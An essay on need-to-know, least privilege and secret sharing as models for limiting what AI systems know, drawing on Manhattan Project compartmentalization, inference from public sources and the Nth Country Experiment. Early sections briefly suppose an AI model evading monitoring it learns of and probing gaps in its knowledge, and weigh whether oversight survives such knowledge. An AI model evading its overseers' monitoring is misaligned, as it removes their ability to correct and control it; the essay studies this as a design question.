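# Need-to-know, least privilege and secret sharing as precedents for limiting what AI knows

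## What need-to-know, least privilege and secret sharing restrict

Need-to-know, least privilege and secret sharing limit how much any one member of a system can know or do. Armies and intelligence agencies apply need-to-know to people, computer engineers apply least privilege to programs and their users, and cryptographers devised secret sharing for keys and other valuable numbers. Each causes some inconvenience but limits the damage when a person talks, a program fails or a holder turns dishonest. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed similar limits for AI. A developer might, for instance, train a model without the literature on biological weapons or hide from it how its overseers monitor it. How far the older practices can guide such proposals depends on exactly what each one restricts.

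### What each practice limits

Need-to-know is the rule that even people the government has cleared as trustworthy get only the information their task requires. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs American state secrets, lets a person see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the specific information for an authorised government function. Because need depends on the job, a general with the highest clearance has no right to see a file unrelated to his command.

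*NCSC Technical Report*, a review of database security by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes two ways that agencies enforce need-to-know. Informally, whoever physically holds a document decides whether a colleague needs it. Someone may lose their job over a wrong decision, but it does not normally count as a compromise of the secret, because the colleague had clearance. The formal method is compartmentalization, in which the agency divides its material into parts and admits individuals only to the parts they work on. Both methods limit what people are told, but not what they work out for themselves.

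Least privilege is the corresponding rule for computers. The entry *least privilege* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the principle that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. A program that prints payslips needs to read the payroll file, but it doesn't need to change that file or open anyone's email. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* treats permission to read and permission to write as separate, so the program can be given only the first. If it has a bug, or an intruder takes it over, the payroll may leak, but the program's access can't be used to change anyone's salary.

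Secret sharing limits what a single holder can reconstruct. It splits a secret into shares so that a set number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Cutting a six-digit safe combination in half fails this test, because each holder of three digits has only a thousand possibilities left to try, down from a million. To share the digit 7 without this leak, one can pick a random digit, say 4, give it to one person, and give another person the 3 that must be added to make 7 (dropping the tens if the sum passes 9). The person with the 3 learns nothing about the secret, because the other share could be any digit and so the secret could be too.

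The cryptographer Adi Shamir extended this to any number of holders and any threshold in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). His example is a company that signs its cheques with a digital key. Each executive carries a card with one share of the key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature.

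### Knowledge, access and authority

Access, knowledge and authority usually go together, but different people can hold them. Suppose a family goes abroad for a month. Their neighbour has access to the house because she has a key to water the plants. Their accountant knows what the family earns and owes but has never been inside. Their solicitor has the authority to sell the house under a power of attorney, without having a key or having read a bank statement.

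Access easily leads to knowledge. A neighbour who can open the desk can read the letters, and the Obama administration's order defines access as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. The family can later ask for the key back and cancel the power of attorney, but they can't take back what the neighbour has read. Need-to-know therefore has to be applied before information is shared, while an administrator can tighten a program's privileges at any time.

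Need-to-know mainly limits knowledge. Least privilege limits access, and it also limits authority when permissions cover acts such as paying or deleting. Secret sharing withholds knowledge of a key in order to withhold the authority the key carries.

### Secrets from outsiders, and harm from inside

People adopt these rules for two reasons that are easily confused. One is to keep a secret from outsiders. Fewer people should know it because each of them might reveal it, sell it or lose documents containing it. The special access programs in the Obama administration's order follow this reasoning. Officials may create one only for information under exceptional threat, or where a statute requires it, and must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. They do not suspect the colleagues they leave out, most of whom have no particular wish to learn the secret.

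The other reason is to limit the harm a component can do if it errs or turns hostile. Least privilege mostly serves this purpose, and so does the cheque scheme, which guards against an executive misusing his own valid card.

These aims can lead to opposite designs. Shamir notes that a key is most secure in one well-guarded place, such as a safe or a human brain, although a single accident can then destroy it. Having one holder takes the first aim to its limit, but it is about the worst arrangement for the second, because that holder can do everything. Sharing the key involves more people, but none of them can act alone.

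Most proposals for AI are of the second kind, in which the party kept ignorant is the possible adversary. For example, a developer hides monitoring from a model because the model might evade it. Removing weapons knowledge is a partial exception, because the adversary there is often a person who would ask a compliant model for help. Keeping a possible adversary ignorant is harder. A clerk who does not know what happens in the next room usually doesn't try to find out, but a system with some reason to find out can keep investigating the gaps in what it knows, and the gaps themselves are clues. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the journal of the US National Security Agency, gives the example of a flight with no cargo listed, where the blank may attract the curiosity that the secrecy was meant to avoid.

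### Inference and aggregation

People can work out a withheld fact from facts they are allowed to have, which is called inference. Ashby and colleagues stress that no security mechanism fails when this happens. The leak comes from the meaning of the information, and the main threat is an authorised user who is allowed to see only some of the data.

In an example from the NSA article, an office called XYZ specialises in Russian, and the link between the office and its specialty is confidential. The unclassified record gives the specialty as "Language", which is a cover story, and lists the office's real telephone number. An unclassified phone book shows who answers that number, and an unclassified table of staff education shows what those people studied. Anyone who consults all three can make a good guess at the specialty, although every entry obeyed the classification rules. *Inference and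 Cover Stories* proposes a second cover story, for the telephone number, but there may still be other ways to infer the specialty.

Even an uncertain guess can do damage. Ashby and colleagues count it as a leak when an unauthorised conclusion becomes more likely than the owner of the secret can accept. They also point out that much of the research conveniently assumes the adversary reasons only from what is in the database. Real adversaries also use common sense and specialist knowledge of the field. Auxiliary information is what an adversary already knows from elsewhere and can combine with what the owner releases, and the owner seldom has a list of it.

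Aggregation means collecting items that are harmless individually but sensitive together. A saboteur gains little from learning that one circuit in a communications network has failed, but a list of every failed circuit may show that the whole network now depends on one remaining link. The Obama administration's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

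Specialists disagree about classification by compilation. The Federation of American Scientists, commenting on the same wording in an earlier order, called it a disputed area that lends itself to misuse. Arvin Quist went further in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, arguing that officials should not classify a bare compilation at all. He reasoned that if every item is open, an adversary can collect the items and build the same list, and that if the list gives something away, someone has misjudged at least one of the items. He cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves it unclear whether a list of 23 or 499 should be classified.

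Quist also argues that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing them all does none. That seems wrong, because each circuit report matters only in combination with the others. He could reply that some of the reports should then be secret, but Ashby and colleagues note that treating every circuit as sensitive is impractical for the people who run the network, which is why such policies exist. His practical point, that a limit on aggregation works only if someone can control how many pieces one party collects, is harder to answer. In 1982 an appeals court let the US Army refuse a reporter's request for resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units, although Army regulations had listed a single unit's rating as unclassified. By then the Army had classified the single ratings as well.

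### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a cryptographic system should stay secure when an adversary knows everything about it except the key. The principle goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon restated it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023) argues more generally in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

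The principle allows people to keep designs and other information secret, but it distinguishes secrets that security can safely depend on from those it cannot. A password is a subjective secret because someone chose it, and its owner can quickly choose another. A physical constant is an objective secret, which nobody can change and others can measure for themselves. When an AI system does not know how its developer monitors it, the test is whether the monitoring would still work if it did know. If it would, the system's ignorance is extra protection. Otherwise, the protection lasts only as long as the ignorance does, and the developer may not notice when it ends.

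### Where an AI system's information lies

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict and produce more of it. Its information lies in three places. The first is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What a model has learned is spread across the weights, so a developer cannot look up a fact and delete it the way one deletes a file. Data filtering, the subject of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), instead removes documents or passages on a chosen topic before training. The second place is the context, the text the model receives when it is used, such as instructions, a user's question or an attached report. The third is whatever the model can reach through tools. A model that acts through files, email or a browser is called an AI agent.

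Need-to-know applies to an AI's context with little change, because deciding what goes into the context is much like briefing a person. Least privilege applies to its tools. Neither practice closely matches limiting what the weights contain, because filtering training data is more like controlling someone's whole education than controlling a briefing.

Restricting information in one place also does little to restrict it in the others. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data and then adds a search tool restores the model's access to it. A model can also get around limits by inference, combining a new document with what it learned from a large share of everything people have published. In the terms of the database problem, that training is auxiliary information on an enormous scale. The model might therefore infer a good deal from a page that a clerk would learn nothing from.

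Some proposals would restrict more than a list of facts. A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict what people think, want or approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons for caution about designs for very capable AI that rely on such models. They include models learned from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, as well as attempts to imitate other aspects of human thinking. Withholding human models from a system means withholding an ability as well as facts, and almost any text that people write is evidence about how they think.

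These different arrangements can be compared by asking who is kept ignorant, of what kind of fact, by what means, with what burden, and what they could still infer. In the company cheques example, no executive knows the signing key, which is a number that someone generated. The key is divided into shares, so an executive has to find two colleagues whenever a cheque needs signing, and nothing about the key can be inferred from one or two shares. In the case of office XYZ, readers of the unclassified record don't know a specialty that the office's staff practise every day. A vague entry in a table hides the specialty with almost no effort, but readers can infer it from a phone book and a list of degrees.

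## The Manhattan Project: secrecy by division of knowledge, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Army took charge of it in June 1942 and that autumn gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been running all the Army's construction in the United States, including the Pentagon. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, puts the peak workforce above 160,000 and the total cost above $2 billion. Groves wanted to keep most of these people from knowing they were helping to build a bomb, and he largely succeeded.

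### How Groves divided the project

The main sites were hundreds of miles apart. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the ordinary kind. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and university laboratories in Chicago and Berkeley did much of the supporting research. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), which describes him as the only person who knew the whole project. Employees wore badges that showed their clearance. Those with red or blue badges generally knew only their own task, while white badges marked the senior scientists and engineers who knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

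The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, describes the written rules. They began with need-to-know and also required managers to organise employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the project. No team could inspect or discuss another's work. The Army also applied the policy to documents and materials. Its officers divided plant blueprints so that no single part revealed much, forbade firms to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. These last measures were meant to prevent people from piecing information together, since a supplier who filled a whole order might be able to guess what it was for.

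The Army used code names and cover stories where silence would have been awkward. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2005)* records that a chemist who joined Oak Ridge in 1943 knew uranium only as "Tuballoy". Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false account of the process they ran and what it produced.

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart" of security. He also thought it improved efficiency by "making our people stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to make a specific product, and scientists who could see everything would be distracted by whatever interested them. His rule was that each man should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. Fences and badges make it easy to withhold information, but supplying what each man needs depends on somebody knowing what his job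 requires. Much of what went wrong inside the project came from failures to supply that information.

Groves applied the policy to Congress too, and refused access to anyone who had only rank or office to justify it. That became difficult in early 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June, and those leaders kept the secret from nearly everyone else in Congress. In 1945 a congressman asked about rumours of waste. Stimson talked him out of objecting on the floor of the House, and the congressman later toured Oak Ridge with four colleagues. Goldberg links this secrecy to the decision to use the bomb. The project's leaders expected a hostile investigation if the war ended before the bomb was used, and he thinks this almost certainly played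 some part in the decision.

### Discussion inside the fence

Oppenheimer had to persuade scientists to leave other war research and move to a closed site in the desert. The Army first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists he badly wanted to recruit, thought scientific questions should not be settled by a chain of command. *Oppenheimer and Groves*, a short history of the two men's partnership, says that Groves then signed a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. It remained civilian after 1943 as well.

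Oppenheimer also insisted on a weekly colloquium, open to holders of the white badge, where he and others reviewed the laboratory's progress and unsolved problems, because he thought the problems were too hard to solve without such exchanges. Need-to-know depends on someone being able to say in advance who needs which fact. A foreman usually can, but in research the person with the missing idea may be working on something else and not know that anyone is stuck.

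In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk given decades later, Richard Feynman recalls visiting Chicago as a physicist in his twenties, before Los Alamos was ready. His instructions were to go from group to group and learn each problem well enough to start work on it. During one explanation he asked why they didn't do it another way, and within half an hour the man explaining had solved a problem that had held the group up for three months. Feynman is telling this story about himself, and one lucky suggestion proves little, but a strict rule against discussing other people's work prevents this kind of exchange.

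Groves allowed this openness only within Los Alamos. In June 1943 he, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, agreed that scientists at the two laboratories could exchange only information that would benefit the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part, excluded subjects such as weapons and production schedules, and reserved the most sensitive questions for visits to Chicago by Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the terms might prove too strict, and Oppenheimer soon complained that his links to the other sites were inadequate. Edward Condon, a senior physicist, found even the arrangements at Los Alamos too restrictive. He left after a month, saying that the policy meant attempting a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back".

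### Spies with clearance

Most workers never learned what they were making. The National Counterintelligence Center also reports that investigators found no German or Japanese espionage against the project, but this is weaker evidence for Groves's system than it seems, because Germany had little reason to look. Its leaders had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to matter, and Goldberg argues that they could not imagine anyone else succeeding where German science could not. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), citing the declassified official history, reports that the project's security staff opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks. Most leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. In late 1943, for example, Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service about a secret weapon at Oak Ridge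 that might end the war.

The Soviet Union, then an ally, had much more success at spying on the project. At Berkeley, Communist employees passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Counterintelligence agents identified those employees in 1943, and the laboratory dismissed them. A Soviet agent with an engineering background then obtained a good deal of technical material from Chicago before the FBI learned of him in April 1944. None of the spies at Los Alamos, where the information was most valuable, were caught until after the war.

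Three of the Los Alamos sources are now well known. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came with the British team and gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. David Greenglass was an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist. Theodore Hall was a physicist who arrived from Harvard at 18. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, from decrypted Soviet cables, and the United States never prosecuted him.

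Compartments limited these men to what their positions let them see. Greenglass could describe parts that he had handled or heard about, but he could not have explained the theory behind them. Fuchs worked on the theory, so any version of need-to-know that let him do his job also gave him the secrets it involved. The colloquia presumably let Fuchs and Hall hear about more than their own work, although it is hard to say how much of what they passed on came from there. Compartments also do not stop an outsider from combining what separate sources report. Soviet intelligence had several sources and could compare and combine their reports, which Groves forbade his own employees to do.

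The other safeguard was to deny spies clearance, but Groves accepted risks for the sake of speed. In July 1943 he ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer, whose relatives and friends included Communists and former Communists, as "absolutely essential to the project", although a security officer had suggested replacing him as soon as possible. Groves seems to have judged Oppenheimer's loyalty correctly. But he was willing to take the risk because trained scientists were scarce, and they were scarce across the whole project. Compartments were supposed to limit the damage if someone who had been cleared proved disloyal.

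People also undid the separation of information for their own convenience. Feynman tells of returning to Los Alamos after the war and needing a document on a Saturday. The library's vault had armed guards and a lock he didn't understand, but the man in charge of declassification had grown tired of walking there and kept copies of all its documents in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman tried the digits of pi on one cabinet, then those of the mathematical constant e, which opened it. All nine had the same combination. Feynman also mentions that when his wife died in Albuquerque during the war, he went there in a car borrowed from his friend Fuchs, who used the same car to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

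### Inference from silence

Groves worried about inference and aggregation as well as theft. Isegoria's blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces the rules for publication from Groves's memoirs. They barred anything that disclosed vital information or might draw attention to the project. Groves thought it particularly important to keep such matters away from readers who knew enough science to guess what was going on. Their scientific knowledge was auxiliary information, which would let a nuclear physicist infer more than most readers could from a paragraph about a new factory in Tennessee.

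Secrecy measures can themselves be clues. When Feynman's group left Princeton for Los Alamos, officials told them not to buy their train tickets at the small local station, where a run of tickets to Albuquerque would look odd. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else bought theirs elsewhere, he could safely buy his there. The clerk had watched crates of equipment leave for Albuquerque for weeks, and greeted him with "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" Press censorship had the same problem on a national scale, because the government had to tell newspapers and radio stations what not to mention in order to keep atomic energy out of the news. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship sent all American editors and broadcasters a list of forbidden topics that included atomic fission, uranium and heavy water. Groves had hesitated over the plan because he feared it might do more harm than good. The same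 office persuaded him to let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some news, because printing none would have attracted more attention than a few dull stories about land purchases.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had published on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1940, made the most famous inference of this kind. In the usual account, he went to a university library in early 1942, while serving in the air force, to see how physicists abroad had responded to his work. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

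Fission papers really had stopped appearing, well before Groves took over. From 1939, refugee physicists in the United States had urged their colleagues to hold back fission research, and a committee set up in April 1940 got most of them to do so. Goldberg writes that many scientists outside the programme said after the war that they had realised something was going on when nuclear physics papers suddenly disappeared. He names none of them, and people tend to remember having guessed correctly, so their accounts make Flyorov's reasoning believable without confirming the details of his story.

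It is unclear how much difference his letter made. Soviet intelligence already had reports of British bomb research by the end of 1941, so Moscow did not need the letter to learn that such work existed. He could also infer from the silence only that there was a programme, not how to build a bomb. Much of that knowledge, however, was physics, an objective secret that capable people could rediscover, as the Nth Country Experiment later set out to test.

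### Unsafe storage at Oak Ridge

Feynman tells two stories about how ignorance caused harm inside the project. Both need checking against other evidence, because they come from the same entertaining talk, in which he usually presents himself as the hero.

The plants at Oak Ridge were going to handle large amounts of enriched uranium, the purified material that can sustain a chain reaction. Senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and those below them knew less. Los Alamos kept sending instructions for measuring the product's purity, but the staff at Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and watch. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place.

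When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium dissolved in water. The plant was still practising with ordinary uranium, so the solution was harmless. He asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way. They said they would, unaware that this was dangerous. The Army had considered the danger but dismissed it because the plant would never hold as much enriched uranium as a bomb needed. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and that slow neutrons split uranium far more readily. A much smaller amount in water can therefore start a chain reaction that kills people nearby with radiation. According to Feynman, officers took the alarm that followed as proof that they should never have let any information reach Oak Ridge.

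Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not another stack on the other side of the same wall. The remedies were fairly simple and involved spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff the safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. After Feynman's lecture, the staff formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plants.

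The two stacks of boxes are the best argument for Feynman's position. Someone who knows only the limit on boxes per room will obey it and still stack more against the other side of the wall, because they don't know that neutrons pass through walls. To prevent this with rules alone, the people writing them would have to foresee every dangerous arrangement. Someone who knows why the boxes must be kept apart can deal with an arrangement that no one foresaw. A similar argument arises over whether language models refuse dangerous requests better when they know the hazard.

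The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that Feynman spent a short time at Oak Ridge helping engineers work out safe procedures for storing material, but not the detail of the colonel at the window or Feynman's belief that the plant would otherwise have blown up. Still, the trip makes sense only if Oak Ridge lacked knowledge that Los Alamos had, as the secrecy system was designed to ensure.

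### The computing group that learned its purpose

In the second story, ignorance slowed the work. Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines for the long calculations needed to predict how the bomb would behave. The Army supplied clever young technicians with engineering ability from its Special Engineer Detachment, but told them nothing about what the numbers meant. Feynman says that they finished three problems in nine months. He took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission from security for him to lecture the men on the purpose of their work. They were thrilled to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They began to work nights without supervision and to invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months.

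Understanding the calculation may have helped the technicians with one of their inventions, a faster way to correct errors. When a machine made an error, they used to go back and repeat the work from that point. They noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then a few more in the cycle after. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error. It went through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty, and when it caught up, they replaced the bad numbers. People who didn't know what the numbers meant might have noticed the pattern too, but they would have had less reason to look for it or trust it.

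By Feynman's figures, the rate of work rose ninefold, from one problem every three months to three a month. The dates are plausible. Archer (2021) writes in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* that the punched-card facility was in place by April 1944, which leaves room for nine slow months and three fast ones before the bomb test of July 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own account is similar, with the first calculation taking three months and later ones less than three weeks. But Feynman's talk isn't quite consistent, because he later has a colleague remark that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, which would make the gain about sixfold.

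Learning the purpose of the work probably helped a good deal, especially with the night work and the inventions, but no one can say how much of the ninefold gain it explains. The lecture coincided with a change of management. By Feynman's account, the group's founder, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in making the machines do clever things that he had stopped supervising anyone before Feynman arrived. The group also started running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours, which raises output whatever the operators know. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Feynman's refinement of the process and does not mention the lecture. Feynman's role is also open to some doubt, because *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a history of the project's computing, describes Eldred Nelson as leading the group after Frankel, with Feynman as a consultant who worked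 well with the Army technicians.

### The dispute over delay

Many of the scientists believed that secrecy had slowed the project. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start it by getting Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier. He said that, because of the compartments, he and his colleagues "did not put two and two together" and realise that enough of the right kind of uranium could be produced.

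Szilard's claim of an eighteen-month delay is very large, and his example fits Groves's system badly. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had concluded by late 1941 that a bomb was almost certainly feasible, nearly a year before Groves took command. The missed connection therefore seems to belong mostly to the earlier civilian committees, which had adopted strict compartmentalization in 1940. Goldberg's account also suggests other reasons for slow progress. Money was short, influential advisers doubted that a bomb would come in time for the war, and none of the six or seven methods for separating uranium had yet given a clear result. Szilard weakened his own case on another occasion by saying that compartments had not worked very well because significant matters leaked through. If so, they can't have held up the science as much as he claimed.

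More moderate complaints are harder to dismiss. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be free of the restrictions, because he feared that poor exchange of data was delaying solutions. British scientists who arrived around that time thought the existing compartments made efficient work impossible, and they then found the Americans using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them. James Franck, a physicist in the Chicago laboratory, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but he said the policy had wasted talent and time.

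The historian Stanley Goldberg defended Groves. In *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), he complained that popular histories had made too much of the scientists' brilliance, when their work was one of many essential components of the project. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that Goldberg's research led him to see Groves as a genius at putting large organisations together. Groves broke an enormous undertaking into manageable pieces and reassembled them, and the country had a bomb in under three years. *General Groves Invented the Atomic Bomb* (Anker, 2025) goes further and credits Groves, rather than Oppenheimer, with inventing the bomb.

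Much of this defence is convincing. Groves ordered full-sized factories without waiting for pilot plants, and he secured the highest priority for scarce materials. Those decisions must have saved a great deal of time, perhaps more than secrecy lost. But the scientists' complaint was that the project, though fast, could have been faster. Goldberg's strongest point concerns dividing tasks, which doesn't require dividing knowledge. A manager can give each team one piece of a job and also tell it what the piece is for. After the lecture that Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to give, every technician in the computing group went back to the same machines and cards.

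## Nuclear weapon secrets worked out from public sources

The Manhattan Project limited what its workers knew by controlling what they saw on the job. After August 1945 the American government wanted to keep the design of nuclear weapons from people it didn't employ, in countries that had their own physicists and libraries. In the 1960s one of its laboratories hired a few young physicists to find out whether they could design a nuclear weapon from published material. In 1979 a journalist tried to work out from public sources how the hydrogen bomb, the far more powerful successor to the first atomic weapons, was designed, and the government took his magazine to court.

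### Facts that other people can find

In February 1946 the physicist L. N. Ridenour told a Senate committee that the word "secret" was misleading when applied to science. He said that nobody could find out a number he had thought of and told no one, but other people could find out how much uranium a bomb needed even if he refused to tell them. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, quotes this testimony in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of the study of classification he wrote for the Department of Energy.

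The time and place of an invasion are a subjective secret, like a password. They fit into a few words that anyone can understand, so they are easy to steal. But the planners can change them after a leak, and they no longer need to be secret once the invasion starts.

An objective secret differs in all these ways. Quist's example is the number of neutrons that a uranium atom releases when it splits. Scientific secrets are harder to pass on because they usually take long reports to explain and training to understand. But competent scientists with the right materials can measure the number, and it never stops mattering.

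A weapon's design falls somewhere between these, because engineers can usually exploit a fact of nature in several ways. Quist counts it as objective, since another country can arrive at its own working method. Groves told Congress much the same in October 1945, saying that other nations could solve the same problems if they spent the money, labour and time, and that it was "merely a case of relative speed".

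Secrecy about objective facts can therefore gain time, and sometimes that time is valuable. The historian Peter Galison writes in *Removing Knowledge* (2004) that the physicists' wartime ban on publishing fission research had an immediate effect in Germany, where scientists struggled on with heavy water when graphite would have served them far better. But if the usual story about Flyorov is true, the same ban led him to conclude that the Americans were working on a bomb. Ridenour thought that in the long run a country should rely on its scientists to stay ahead, which they would do best if they could talk freely.

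### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth nuclear power when it tested a bomb in 1960, and analysts who had been asking which country would be fourth began to write about the "Nth country". In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began an experiment to see whether a few capable physicists could design a credible weapon without secret information.

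The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates at Berkeley and Illinois. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined in March 1965. None of them knew how nuclear weapons were designed. According to the Archive, Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at Livermore, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), he left after a few months and Selden replaced him.

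The physicists could read anything unclassified, use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, because the laboratory worried that a raised eyebrow would reveal whether an idea was right. They still needed security clearances, because American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, which officials call "born classified". Their own design work would therefore be classified, even though they could not use classified information to produce it.

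The physicists aimed to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, or explosive force, that would give a small nation more influence in its foreign relations. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" would pay for only one kind of bomb material. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it interested them more, and admitted they could have finished the other much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who reviewed the design for the laboratory, thought this was a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results.

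The laboratory had planned on one year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" on paper followed in April 1967. Selden later said they went to the library, looked under every relevant subject and followed one publication to the next. Much had been published by then, some of it because the American and Soviet governments had been promoting civilian nuclear power.

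The most useful public fact was that an atomic bomb could be built. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes Groves's remark to Congress that the world's scientists had learned more from the fact that "the thing went off" than they could have from anything else. The Livermore physicists also listed this knowledge as one of their advantages over wartime Los Alamos, whose staff had not been sure a bomb was possible.

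Whether their bomb would have worked is disputed. Eby and Germain checked the design with computer programs that the physicists did not have and got different numbers. They wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted, but government censors have removed so much of the surrounding text that outside readers cannot tell how large the error was. For a long time, the evidence that the bomb would have worked came mostly from a conversation that Dobson recalled decades later. By Dobson's account, James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the laboratory's report, told the physicists after a final briefing that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

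In *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, found this too vague to rely on. He noted that nothing legible in the report suggests that anyone except the physicists expected the design to perform as predicted. He concluded that there was no evidence of success, and guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, well below the Hiroshima bomb's yield of about 15 kilotons.

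Documents in the National Security Archive's collection show that "no evidence" is too strong. Frank introduced a classified briefing on the experiment by saying that two facts about it were unclassified: the physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department official's note inviting colleagues to the briefing described the design as workable. So people with access to the details counted the experiment a success, although neither statement gives a figure for the yield. This is compatible with what Eby and Germain wrote, since a design may well explode with great force even if the physicists had no good grounds for the yield they predicted.

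The result may not apply to other people. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory. Their report had a section on "possible security leaks" they noticed there and in the open literature, but censors have removed its contents. If the leaks helped them, an outsider could have done less in the same time. The physicists also produced only a design. They estimated that plants to make the bomb material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run. The Archive still considers access to the material the main barrier, which suggests that the secrecy of the design was never the main obstacle.

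The Department of Energy partly declassified the report in 1995 but still withholds the main conclusions, the technical appendices and the bibliography. Everything in that bibliography was open to the public when the physicists read it. The list is secret because a reader could use it to pick out the useful publications from the thousands on physics and explosives.

### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wanted more public debate about the arms race and thought an article revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb would draw attention to it. He used public sources and what The Christian Science Monitor called "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists". *The Progressive*, a small left-leaning magazine in Wisconsin, agreed to publish the article. In early March 1979, federal officials told the editors that it contained restricted data, the legal category for information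 about nuclear weapons. When the two sides could not agree, the government went to court.

Judge Warren barred the magazine from publishing its article on the H-bomb. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is dated 28 March. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reports that he had hoped to avoid setting what might be "a dangerous precedent".

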